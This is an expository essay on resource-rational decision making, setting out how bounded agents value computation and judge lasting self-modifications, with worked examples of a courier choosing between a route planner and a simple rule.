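# Resource-rational self-modification and the value of computation

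## Bounded agents and the cost of deciding

Resource rationality is a standard for judging decisions when deciding itself uses limited computational resources. An agent meets it by making the best use of those resources, counting their cost against the decision's benefit. Resource-rational self-modification applies this standard to changes an agent makes to its own way of deciding. The agent adopts a lasting change when the computation it saves over all future decisions is worth more than the change costs. A commuter who settles on one train to avoid studying the timetable again has made a small change of this kind. A chess program that could rewrite its own search routine might make a much larger one.

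The modern literature begins with the economist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that people find the best option, however much effort it takes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon proposed replacing this idealised figure with one whose information and computing capacity match those of real organisms, and he called the result bounded rationality. A bounded agent has limited time, memory or energy for computing, and therefore cannot always find the best action. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, stresses that Simon also treated the agent's own limits of memory and processing as givens of the problem, like the external environment.

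### Agents and expected utility

This literature defines agents broadly. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, take an agent to be a physical entity viewed in terms of what it perceives and does. They describe its behaviour by a function that assigns an action to every possible sequence of percepts received so far. How the agent produces that action depends on the program its hardware runs, and two programs can produce the same actions using very different amounts of computation.

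A utility function supplies the measure of success. It assigns a number u(s, a) to taking action a when the world is in state s, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The numbers can express an engineer's specification, say, or an organism's reproductive fitness, and Icard notes that the agent itself need not represent them anywhere. When the agent does not know the state, the usual yardstick is expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by the probability p(s) of each state:

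EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(s, a), summed over all states s.

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, uses the Israeli missile-defence system Iron Dome to show why a plainly stated goal, such as stopping incoming missiles from doing harm, is not enough for the control software. Interceptions sometimes fail, each one takes two missiles at $50,000 apiece, and many of the incoming rockets are cheap, inaccurate and headed for empty fields. The software therefore has to weigh expected harm against expected cost for each rocket, and a utility function puts both on one scale.

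### What perfect choice would cost

Omohundro then writes down what a perfectly rational agent would do over N steps. At each step the agent receives a sensation and picks an action. It has a utility for every complete sequence of sensations, and a prior that gives the probability of each sequence for every way the agent might act. The rational action at each step maximises expected utility, assuming the agent also chooses rationally at every later step. The formula fits on one line, but computing it directly takes on the order of N·S^N·A^N operations, where S and A are the numbers of possible sensations and actions at each step.

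An agent with A possible actions and S possible sensations at each step faces S^N·A^N possible histories over N steps, and working through each history takes about N operations. With ten sensations, ten actions and ten steps, that comes to 10^21 operations, which would take a machine performing a billion operations a second more than 30,000 years. Faster hardware hardly helps, because each further step in this example multiplies the work by about a hundred. A machine a million times as fast could look only three steps further ahead in roughly the same time.

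Omohundro concludes that in most environments an agent has to approximate. The exponential count applies to the direct method, so it does not prove that every decision problem is hard. Many problems have structure that a better method can exploit. For example, if the future depends only on the present state of the world, an agent can merge all the histories that lead to the same state and skip most of the work. Russell and Subramanian give an argument that does not depend on exponential growth. Choosing takes computation and computation takes time, so outside trivial environments no agent can do exactly what perfect rationality demands at every instant. An agent can achieve a weaker property, which they call calculative rationality, if it eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started thinking. They point out that this is worth little in practice, because a calculatively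 rational chess program finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.

On Icard's view, the perfect standard still applies in a sense: someone betting on the millionth digit of π ought to back the correct digit, whether or not she can work it out. But that standard cannot evaluate the process of working it out. Doing so requires counting the cost of computation, and Icard does this in the simplest available way, by defining the value of running a decision program as its performance at the task minus the cost of the computing it uses.

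The cost of computing is an opportunity cost, the value that the same time, memory or energy would have had in another use. These resources have too many uses to list, so theorists tend to measure how much of a resource the program consumes, in seconds, computing steps or molecules of ATP, and convert the amount into utility at a fixed rate. The rate matters because multiplying every utility by ten can change which program is best unless the computing costs are also multiplied by ten, even though it does not change which action has the highest expected utility.

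### Deliberation, heuristics and changes that last

Deliberation means choosing an action by modelling the consequences of possible actions and comparing them against the goal. The planner is the part of an agent that deliberates. A heuristic is a procedure that takes little computation and picks an action without working out its consequences each time, such as taking the usual road or ordering whatever the last customer ordered.

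Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) describes it as solving the problem of how to solve a problem. In its smallest version, known as Hamlet's problem, the only options are to think further or act now. The value of computation is the expected improvement from thinking further minus the cost of that thinking.

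Omohundro considers systems that approximate rational action as well as their computing resources permit. He finds that as those resources grow, the architecture moves from stimulus and response through simple learning and memory to deliberation, and only then to metareasoning and self-improvement. Since an agent in this account deliberates only once it has enough resources, the account gives no reason to treat deliberation as the norm and heuristics as lapses from it. Icard reports a suggestion that an agent with unlimited resources would waste its time by deliberating, because deliberation is a response to scarce resources.

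Metareasoning need not alter the agent, which can decide to stop thinking about one problem and then approach the next in the same way. Self-modification is a change an agent makes to its own decision procedure, beliefs or goal that persists into later decisions. Omohundro (2008) treats it as one kind of action, directed at the agent's own software or physical structure. Some of these changes would greatly harm the agent, and others would help it reach its goals for as long as it exists.

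*Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle, 1988) describes an agent with both temporary and lasting control over its reasoning. The agent can decide directly how much to reason and along which path, and it can also select "laws of thought", standing rules that fix how much reasoning happens automatically. It may revise its beliefs and preferences too, which Doyle admits is unconventional, since philosophers and economists usually treat these as fixed or slow to change. Doyle also observes that people need effort over time to change a habit, and that memory, attention and powers of calculation limit how much effort is available. This applies beyond people, so a lasting change can take a lot of effort to make even when the procedure it installs takes very little computation to run.

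### A courier with two routes

Consider a courier agent that repeatedly chooses between two routes. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. The agent can use its planner, which models the traffic and compares arrival times, or follow a simple rule such as "take the ring road unless it is raining".

| Procedure | How often right | Cost per decision | Net value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
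| Planner | 95% | 2 | 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 |
| Rule | 85% | 0.1 | 0.85 × 10 − 0.1 = 8.4 |

The rule's 85% accuracy is an average over easy and hard decisions. It is right 95% of the time in the easy three quarters and 55% of the time in the hard quarter, which is not much better than choosing between the two routes at random.

If computing were free, the planner would be the better procedure. Once its cost counts, the rule is. An agent that knew these figures, and had to use one procedure for every delivery, would do best to use the rule. If it also expected to face the same kind of choice thousands of times, it would have an evident motive to make the rule permanent. (In practice it would have to find the figures out, and that takes computation too.)

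The example raises the subject's two central questions. One is whether we should expect a bounded agent that can rewrite itself to do so in order to compute less. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the basic reason to think it will: the agent has to find and install an efficiency improvement only once, but benefits from it for the rest of its life.

The table shows how much accuracy is lost by the procedures that use less computation. They also lose goal fidelity, which the table does not show. Goal fidelity is how closely an agent's behaviour tracks its original goal, including when the goal or the circumstances change. Suppose the courier's customers stop caring about speed and start caring about fuel. Given the new goal, the planner can compare the routes by fuel at the next delivery. The rule will keep selecting the road that used to be fast, because it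 contains no record of why that road was a good choice.

### Four ways to compute less

An agent can compute less by removing waste, storing results, approximating, or deleting a capacity. The loss depends on the method, and only removing waste has none.

Removing waste reduces the resources an agent uses to decide without changing its choices. If the courier's planner sorts its list of streets by a slow method, a faster method will yield the same route with less computation. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the agent gets a new program that picks the same actions, though it may pick them sooner. Omohundro's example of the drive towards efficiency, a chess robot that improves its search algorithms, fits most naturally here. His argument is also strongest here, since the robot need give up only the effort of finding and installing the improvement. It is harder to tell whether the argument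 also applies to changes that require giving up something more.

An agent can use memory to avoid repeated computation by recording each answer it works out and looking it up when the same case returns. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Researchers have used a great deal of computation to find the shortest solution from any configuration, which is never more than 20 moves, and he describes the result as a gigantic lookup table with little structure. Stored answers are exact, but only for the cases that someone has worked out and under the goal and circumstances that held at the time. A table with an entry for every possible sequence of N sensations also needs S^N entries, so the memory required grows exponentially, as the operation count does.

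An agent that approximates accepts some worse answers in order to use less memory and computation. Griffiths reports that the fastest human cube-solvers need around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred move sequences, and the method fits in a short booklet. The courier's rule is a similar approximation. It is easy to store and apply, and most of its errors occur in the hard cases.

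Compilation often combines storage and approximation. It turns the results of deliberation into a stored rule, table or trained network that replaces the deliberation. A complete table reproduces the planner's answers exactly, but a network trained on the planner's past choices can give wrong answers in cases the planner never worked through.

Deleting a capacity removes a component, and with it the agent's ability to do what the component did. A courier that adopts the rule but keeps its planner has only approximated. If it then erases the planner, it has also deleted a capacity. Erasing the planner doesn't change the routes the courier picks on an ordinary day, and it saves upkeep, the resources continually needed to keep a component available whether or not the agent uses it. But if a bridge closes, the rule keeps sending the courier towards it every morning. A courier that kept its planner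 can go back to working out the route, at 2 per decision, while one that erased it has only the rule, unless it can rebuild a planner or get one from somewhere else.

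## The value of a computation

A courier that has kept its planner still has to decide, at each delivery, whether to pay 2 to use it. One way to decide is to run a computation whenever its value of computation (VOC) is positive.

### From buying information to buying thought

The idea of valuing a computation comes from the economics of information. In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out how much a decision maker should pay to learn something before choosing. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, asks the same question about things an agent can learn only by thinking. Sezener's example is a chess player in a tournament who is leaning towards a pawn move. She could play it immediately to save clock time, or she could first examine it further, study a bishop move that looks like the best alternative, or look for moves she has overlooked. Each of these three computations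 has its own value.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) credits Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good with independently applying the idea to computation in 1968. Matheson borrowed it from Howard, and Good proposed using it to control search in chess programs. Good later used the name "Type II rationality" for an agent that works out the best way to deliberate before it acts.

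Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) splits the value of running a program into two parts. The object-related value is the expected utility of the best action the agent can now take. The inference-related value is the harm done by the computing itself. The net value of further computation is the rise in the object-related value minus the extra harm. Horvitz had medical decisions in mind, and he counts more than running time as harm. A physician also loses something by waiting for a program's recommendation and by being unable to follow the reasons for it. Because of these harms, a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis.

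Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory of how to control deliberation, in work including *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They divided deliberation into small steps and treated each step as an action with an expected value. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) gives the resulting procedure, in which the agent keeps performing the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation's expected net value is positive, and then takes the action that looks best.

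### The one-step formula

To follow this procedure the agent needs a number for each computation it might perform. The simplest estimate assumes that the agent will act immediately afterwards:

VOC₁(c) = E[ max EU(a | r) ] − max EU(a) − cost(c)

Here r is the result of computation c, EU(a | r) is the expected utility of action a once the agent knows r, and both maxima run over the available actions. E[…] is an average over the possible results of c, weighted by the probability the agent now assigns to each. The one-step value is the expected value of the best action after the computation, minus the value of the best action now, minus the cost.

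Suppose the courier values the ring road at 6 and the river road at 5. One more calculation will change the river road's estimate to 9 or 1, with equal probability. If the new estimate is 9, the courier switches and expects 9. If it is 1, the courier stays with the ring road and expects 6. The average is 7.5, a gain of 1.5 over choosing now, so the calculation is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than 1.5. If the calculation could only change the river road's estimate to 5.5 or 4.5, the courier would take the ring road either way, so the calculation would gain nothing and its use of resources would make it a net loss.

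The probabilities in the formula describe an agent's uncertainty before it has done a calculation, even though the result is not a matter of chance. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, point out that an agent can know exactly how its environment works and still be uncertain which action is best, because it hasn't done the necessary computing.

Russell saves work in game-playing by skipping computations that cannot change the choice of move. A game program considers a tree of possible moves and replies, and a position in the tree is irrelevant if no change in its estimated value could alter which move looks best. He tested a program that skips irrelevant positions by having it play the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time. Alpha-beta search looks ahead to a fixed depth and prunes only lines that it can prove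 useless. Against an opponent searching six moves deep, the program won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions to the opponent's 4.6 million. Against one searching two moves deep, each side won eight games, and the program examined about a fifth as many positions as its opponent. These tournaments were small, and the position counts leave out the work of estimating which positions are worth examining.

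### When the courier should use its planner

The courier's rule matches the planner on easy deliveries and does much worse on hard ones. If the planner is equally accurate on both, its value depends on the delivery as follows.

| Delivery | Planner, net | Rule, net | Value of using the planner instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (one in four) | 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 | 5.5 − 0.1 = 5.4 | +2.1 |
| Easy (three in four) | 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 | 9.5 − 0.1 = 9.4 | −1.9 |
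| Average | 7.5 | 8.4 | −0.9 |

A courier that knows only the averages will never use the planner, so it will score 2.1 less than it could on every hard delivery. If it could recognise hard deliveries without extra computation, it could use the planner for those and the rule for the rest. It would then average 0.75 × 9.4 + 0.25 × 7.5 = 8.925, which is 0.525 better than the rule alone. But estimating the value of a computation also uses resources, and the courier should give up at most 0.525 per delivery to find out which kind it is facing.

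So the average value of deliberating is a poor guide to whether an agent should deliberate in a given case. Using the planner has negative value on average, but the planner is still worth having if the courier can tell when to use it and its upkeep is low enough.

### Free information cannot hurt

On easy deliveries, the planner's value is negative only because of the resources it uses. Apart from those resources, using it instead of the rule gains nothing, because both are right equally often. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that if getting information uses no resources, getting it before choosing cannot lower expected utility, so a gain of zero is the worst an agent can expect. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had sketched another in an unpublished note in the 1920s.

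Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out Good's proof. An agent can choose one of several acts A_j now, or it can first see the result of a free experiment and then choose. The world is in one of several states K_i, and the experiment has possible results e_k. For each result and each act, define

g(k, j) = Σ Pr(K_i) · Pr(e_k | K_i) · U(A_j, K_i), summed over the states i.

The quantity g(k, j) is the share of act A_j's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is e_k. Adding up these shares over all results gives the act's ordinary expected utility. By Bayes's theorem, g(k, j) also equals the probability of e_k times the expected utility of A_j after the agent sees e_k. After seeing e_k, the agent would therefore choose the act with the largest g(k, j).

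An agent that chooses now has to pick a single act for all results, so the best it can expect is

max over j of Σ g(k, j), summed over the results k.

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, so it can expect

Σ [ max over j of g(k, j) ], summed over the results k.

Let A* be the act that is best now. For every result, the largest share is at least as large as A*'s share, because A* is one of the acts being compared. Summing over all results shows that the second quantity is at least as large as the first, which completes the proof. The two are equal only if A* would still be among the best acts after every result that might occur. So free information has positive value exactly when it might give the agent a reason to act differently.

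The argument amounts to saying that an agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. It depends on several assumptions, most of which Skyrms brings out with examples:

- The information costs nothing, in time, money or anything else the agent cares about.
- Getting the information doesn't change the state of the world or the acts available. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it.
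- The agent will update its beliefs by Bayes's rule, and is certain that it will. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.
- The agent will then choose the act with the highest expected utility, and is certain of this too. A compulsive loser, who learns correctly and then picks the worst act, would do better not to look.
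- Expected utility weighs the states by probabilities that do not depend on which act the agent chooses.

The last assumption fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it would be evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that it would also take a second box holding $1,000. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the money is there. If the agent is offered a free look inside the opaque box before choosing, it will refuse. Whatever it saw, it would then prefer to take both boxes, and its taking both would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion clearly false. It is false as a claim about all agents in all situations,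 but the proof is sound where its assumptions hold.

Good's proof concerns experiments with definite results, but a computation may only make an agent somewhat more confident of something. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to uncertain evidence of this kind. Skyrms extends it further, to an agent that gets no outside evidence and merely thinks. He requires that the agent regard the coming change in its beliefs as learning. This means that its present probability for a claim, conditional on its ending up at 70%, must be 70%. Its present probability is therefore the average of the probabilities it expects to end up with. An agent that expects its planner to be biased towards the ring road, and expects to believe the planner anyway, doesn't satisfy this condition and has a reason to avoid thinking even when thinking takes no time or effort.

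A bounded agent can easily break these assumptions. Suppose the courier's planner were right only 80% of the time on easy deliveries, where the rule is right 95% of the time. On those deliveries, a courier that always followed the planner's answer would do worse than one that never consulted it, even if consulting it took no time or effort. Good's theorem applies only if the agent weights the planner's answer by its reliability.

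### Choosing computations as a decision process

The one-step formula treats each computation as if it were the last, but one computation often makes a later one more useful. Hay and colleagues therefore model whole sequences of computations as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions in sequence when their results are uncertain. They call the problem "metalevel" because the steps are computations and the agent acts on the outside world only once, at the end.

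Their main example is an agent choosing among options that each succeed or fail with an unknown probability. The agent can run simulations of an option before it chooses. At the start, it considers every success probability equally likely.

The states of the process are belief states, which record what the agent has learned from its computations so far. In the example, the belief state gives the number of simulated successes s and failures f for each option, and the option's estimated chance of success is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This estimate is 1/2 before any simulations and 2/3 after three successes and one failure.

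The agent can either stop or perform another computation, which in this example means simulating any one option once more. The probability of each possible new belief state depends on the results so far. For the option with three successes and one failure, the next simulation succeeds with probability 2/3, which raises the estimate to 5/7, and fails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 4/7. The probability-weighted average of the new estimates is still 2/3, as Skyrms's condition requires.

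Each computation has a cost c, which the process counts as a negative reward. The stop action ends deliberation and pays the expected utility of whichever option then looks best. If the agent performs N computations before it stops, the value of its way of choosing them is

E[ expected utility of the best option on stopping − c · N ].

This model lets us define the value of a computation (VOC) without assuming that the computation is the last. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) takes the definition from Russell and Wefald's 1991 paper. The VOC of a computation in a belief state is the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of that computation and all those that follow. The optimal policy performs the computation with the highest VOC and stops when no computation has a positive VOC.

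Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the utility deducted for each computation. The value of perfect information is what the agent would gain by learning the true utility of every option before choosing. If perfect information is worth 2 and c is 0.1, the best policy performs at most 20 computations on average. A single run can go on for much longer. In their example, one option succeeds half the time and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Whenever simulations of the second option have produced equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent's beliefs are the same as at the start, so it has the same reason to continue. It may therefore lose more utility to computation than the decision is worth without making a mistake at any step, because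 the utility already deducted doesn't affect whether the next computation is worthwhile.

The model also shows what is wrong with UCT, a method many game programs use to choose simulations. UCT is based on algorithms for "bandit" problems, in which a gambler tries to win as much as possible while finding out which slot machine pays best. A gambler loses money by pulling a bad lever, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues point out that bandit algorithms therefore neglect options that currently look poor, and that they have no rule for when to stop. Their alternative program chose simulations of its immediate moves by estimated information value, stopped when the estimates fell too low, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. In 9×9 Go with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against UCT. The advantage was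 smaller with very few or very many simulations to allocate.

### Why one-step estimates stop too early

The one-step formula can fail in a very small problem. Option A is worth 5 for certain. Option B is worth 10 if two independent propositions, P and Q, are both true, and 0 otherwise. Each proposition has a 50% chance of being true, and checking either one subtracts 0.3 from the payoff.

Without any checks, B has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the agent prefers A. If it checks P and P is false, B is worth 0 and A is still better. If P is true, B's expected utility rises to 5, the same as A's. The best option is worth 5 in both cases, so the check gains nothing and its one-step value is −0.3. The same is true of Q. An agent that relies on the one-step formula will check neither, take A and get 5.

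Suppose instead that the agent checks P, and then checks Q only if P is true. With probability 1/4 it finds both true and takes B for 10, and otherwise it takes A for 5. Before accounting for the checks, its expected utility is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25, a gain of 1.25. Each check reduces utility by 0.3. The agent always runs the first check and runs the second check half the time, so the expected reduction is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, and the net gain is 0.8.

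Working backwards through the metalevel process gives the same answer. Once the agent knows that P is true, checking Q leads to 10 or 5 with equal probability, for an average of 7.5, compared with 5 for stopping. Subtracting 0.3 for the check leaves a gain of 2.2. The first check has a 50% chance of leading to this second check, so its VOC is 0.5 × 2.2 − 0.3 = 0.8. The one-step formula gives −0.3 because it leaves out the second check. The plan remains worthwhile until the amount subtracted per check exceeds about 0.83, but the one-step agent does no checks even when the amount is below that threshold.

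Hay and colleagues show that an agent following the one-step formula can stop too early but never continues when it should stop, because whenever it would compute, the best policy is also to compute. They also show that stopping is right if the agent would stop in its present belief state and in every belief state it could reach from there. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the agent would run a second check if P turned out to be true. According to Callaway and colleagues, one-step estimates work well when each computation improves the decision less than the one before.

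The problem tends to get worse as evidence accumulates. After many simulations, the leading option may be so far ahead that no single result could overturn it, although ten results together might. Hay and colleagues saw this in a test with 25 options. As they reduced the penalty for each simulation, the one-step policy soon stopped improving because it kept reaching states where no single simulation could change the choice.

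### Estimates that look further ahead

An agent could avoid the error by solving the whole metalevel process, as in the example with P and Q, but this is practical only for small problems. Callaway and colleagues computed the best policy for planning problems two and three steps deep, but did not attempt deeper ones because each would have taken well over six hours. For larger problems, an agent needs an estimate that accounts for more than the next computation without examining every sequence.

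Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy. For each option, it considers any number of further computations about that option alone, and compares the result with the best of the other options. It would solve the example with P and Q, because both checks concern option B. With 25 options, it did better than every other policy they tried. However, the policy requires each computation to be about only one option, which is rarely the case in planning. If the courier works out the traffic on a bridge, it learns something about every route that crosses the bridge.

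Callaway and colleagues have the agent learn an approximation to the VOC. They start from two quantities that are easier to compute. One is the one-step gain before cost, which tends to be too low because it ignores later computations. The other is the value of perfect information, which tends to be too high because no real sequence of computations reveals everything. If more computation always improves the expected decision, the true gain lies between them. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates the VOC as a weighted mixture:

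The value of a computation (VOC) can be approximated as a weighted sum of three terms minus a weighted cost: VOC ≈ w₁ · (one-step gain) + w₂ · (value of perfect information) + w₃ · (value of perfect information about the relevant part) − w₄ · cost.

The relevant part consists of the unknowns that bear on the subject of the computation. The first three weights add up to 1. The weight on cost is at least 1, to account for the cost of later computations. The agent finds good weights by trying a set on many simulated problems, measuring how well it does after subtracting the cost of its computations, and adjusting the weights. In the example with P and Q, the one-step gain is 0 and perfect information is worth 1.25. Putting all the weight on perfect information and a weight of 1.5 on cost gives 1.25 − 0.45 = 0.8, the exact value of the first check.

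Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem, scoring each policy by its rewards minus a penalty for computing. In the simplest, the agent had to decide how long to collect evidence before predicting one of two outcomes. The learned policy scored within about 5% of the best possible at every penalty level, and about 20% better on average than the one-step policy. In the second, the agent chose among two to five options after simulating them. In the third, it planned a path through a branching tree and could uncover the tree's rewards by taking a penalty.

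| Policy | Choosing among options | Planning, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Learned approximation | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered (adapted for planning) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The learned policy reached 99% of the best possible score for choosing among options, which was 0.660, and the blinkered policy did marginally better. The learned policy outperformed the blinkered policy in planning, where the blinkered policy's main assumption fails. On the planning problems small enough to solve exactly, the learned policy reached 98% of the best possible score. Computing as much as possible was by far the worst policy, and in planning the penalty for computing was much larger than the benefit.

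These scores leave out the time the agent spends choosing its computations. Callaway and colleagues counted that time in a further test, in which an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits. The manager can run weather simulations that take between 15 minutes and 16 hours each. Choosing the next simulation took a few milliseconds, and even under a much more pessimistic assumption, the time spent choosing was enough for at most one more simulation. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities. But an even spread is a weak baseline, and the comparison leaves out training time, which is worthwhile only if the agent meets many similar problems. The agent also needs an accurate model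 of what its computations do, which Callaway and colleagues name as a limitation.

Sezener and Dayan address a gap that matters when one decision leads to another. They work on Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a move's value by simulating many possible continuations. An agent using it can usually think again before its later moves, and this affects how good the present move is.

They explain the point with two rooms, one containing two boxes and the other five. Each box holds an unknown amount of money, drawn from the same distribution, and you may take the money from only one box in the room you enter. The rooms are equally good if you must choose a box blindly, but the room with five is better if you can look inside all the boxes after entering. Suppose each box holds 10 or nothing with equal probability. A blind choice is then worth 5 on average in either room. If you can look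 first, the small room is worth 7.5 and the large one about 9.7, because five boxes are less likely than two to all be empty.

The static value of a move is its value if the agent does no more computing before its later choices. The dynamic value is its value if the agent first resolves all its remaining uncertainty. With any realistic amount of later computing, the value lies between the two. Sezener and Dayan define the value of a computation as the expected increase in the value of the best move, using either measure. This definition also counts the benefit of a computation that leaves the next move unchanged but improves a later one, which many earlier definitions ignored.

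The dynamic value includes the benefit of thinking before later choices, but not of further thinking before the present one. Suppose the courier can drive to a junction where it will choose between options A and B. The static value of going there is 5 and the dynamic value is 6.25, which correctly includes the chance of finding both propositions true. If the courier has to choose between A and B now, checking P still has no value on either measure. This problem doesn't arise in Sezener and Dayan's tests, because they assume that simulation results follow a bell curve, so any simulation has some chance of changing the ranking. They also give each method a fixed number of simulations, so it never has to decide whether another is worth running.

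One test used trees with 128 end points, where a move led to the intended branch only three quarters of the time. When the rewards at different end points were correlated, the static method chose better moves than all the other methods tested, though it was the only one that could use the correlations. When the rewards were independent, it tied with a Bayesian version of UCT and beat the others. The dynamic method required too much computation to run on these trees.

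Sezener and Dayan also tested both methods on peg solitaire, a board game in which the player tries to remove as many pegs as possible. The static method did best with few simulations. With many, the dynamic method matched the strongest competing method and beat the rest. This fits the definitions, since an agent with few simulations is close to making the blind choice that the static value assumes. Both methods need a lot of computation to pick each simulation, and Sezener and Dayan acknowledge that the methods may be worth using only when the simulations themselves also need a lot.

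## The value of a lasting change to one's own decision procedure

A courier that estimates the value of planning at every delivery uses resources on each estimate. It could instead change its procedure once, for example by permanently adopting the ring-road rule. To judge such a change, the courier has to add up its effects on all the decisions it will make afterwards.

### From one decision to many

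Suppose an agent is considering a modification m. At each later decision t, counting from 0, the new procedure may use a different amount of computation and may pick a different action. Let s_t be the computation saved, which is the cost of deciding by the old procedure minus the cost of deciding by the new one. Let Δq_t be the change in decision quality, which is the expected utility of the new procedure's action minus that of the old procedure's action. The value of the modification is then

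Value(m) = E[ Σ γ^t · (s_t + Δq_t) ] − (C_find + C_test + C_install), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward by it once for each step the reward lies in the future. E[…] averages over the situations the agent expects to meet. The last three terms are the one-off costs of finding, testing and installing the change. These costs matter because the resources an agent commits to metareasoning are not available for carrying out a solution (Horvitz and Breese, *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, posted online in 2021). Once the agent has found a change, it has already incurred C_find, so C_find should affect whether the agent looks for changes but not whether it installs one it has found.

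For the courier, replacing the planner with the rule saves 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 in computation per delivery. It also lowers accuracy from 95% to 85%, which loses 1 in decision quality, so the net gain is 0.9 per delivery. If the courier loses 50 in total by finding, testing and installing the rule, it makes up the loss after 50 / 0.9, or about 56, deliveries. Each later delivery adds another 0.9, and this continuing gain is the basis of Omohundro's argument that agents will seek efficiency.

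Discounting delays the point at which the courier's gains make up for the initial loss of 50, and can prevent it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the courier needs 81 deliveries to reach that point. Over an endless series of deliveries, its gains add up to 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90, so the change is worth 40. With a discount factor of 0.98, the gains add up to only 45, so they never make up for the loss. A courier that doesn't discount but expects only 40 more deliveries would lose 14 by making the change. Griffiths describes the same effect for learning, where information is worth more to someone with more opportunities left to use it, so we should expect people to explore less as they age.

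### How a lasting change differs from a computation

A computation bears on a decision the agent already faces, but a lasting change also covers situations it has not met. The figure of 0.9 assumes that a quarter of deliveries will be hard. Compared with the planner, the rule gains 1.9 on each easy delivery and loses 2.1 on each hard one. If a share h of deliveries is hard, the average gain is

1.9 × (1 − h) − 2.1 × h = 1.9 − 4h.

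The rule's advantage over the planner reaches zero when 47.5% of deliveries are hard. If the courier moved to a city where half of them were hard, it would do slightly worse with the rule than with the planner, even without counting the resources used to make the rule.

A lasting change may also alter the procedure that judges later changes. Doyle describes an agent that revises its beliefs or preferences and then uses the new ones to judge the next change. If the courier used its planner to assess new rules as well as routes, then without the planner it might be unable to tell that its rule had become a bad one.

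The definition of VOC assumes that the agent continues optimally after a computation. That assumption is unsafe for a self-modification, because the modified agent does the continuing and may do it badly. A fuller definition compares the agent's whole future with and without the change:

The value of a lasting change m to an agent's decision procedure, Value(m), is the agent's expected total discounted net utility if it makes the change minus its expected total discounted net utility if it does not.

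Net utility here means utility minus the cost of computing and of any modifications. In each case, the agent then makes whatever further changes it actually would. The simpler formula gives the same answer when the modification has no effect on later ones. Otherwise it can err in the same way as a one-step VOC estimate. For example, a courier might start recording which deliveries turn out to be hard. Keeping the record takes effort and would not by itself improve any delivery, so the simpler formula gives it a negative value. But the courier might later use the record to learn to recognise hard deliveries with little computation.

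The third difference is that a change may be hard to undo. Good's theorem holds because an agent can always ignore free information. But the agent may be unable to ignore a change to its own procedure, so even a free modification can have negative value.

How easily the agent can undo a change also affects how much testing is worthwhile. Suppose the courier has already spent 30 on finding the rule, and testing and installing it would each cost 10. The courier expects 100 more deliveries and doesn't discount. It thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the rule is right only 60% of the time, in which case the rule would do 1.6 worse per delivery than the planner.

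If the courier could never remove the rule, installing it untested would be worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 160 − 10 = 30. Testing it first, and installing it only if it passed, would be worth 0.8 × (90 − 10) − 10 = 54, so the courier should test it. But if the courier would notice a bad rule after ten deliveries and could switch back for free, installing it untested would be worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 16 − 10 = 58.8, and the courier would do better to skip the test.

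### Using the rule selectively

The courier can use the rule on easy deliveries and the planner on hard ones, which averages 8.925 before any deduction for telling them apart. Deducting 0.2 per delivery for a difficulty check leaves 8.725, still better than the rule alone (8.4) or the planner alone (7.5).

| New procedure | Computation saved | Change in decision quality | Gain per delivery | Deliveries needed to recover 50 |
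|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for every delivery | 1.9 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 56 |
| Rule for easy deliveries, planner for hard ones | 1.225 | 0 | 1.225 | 41 |

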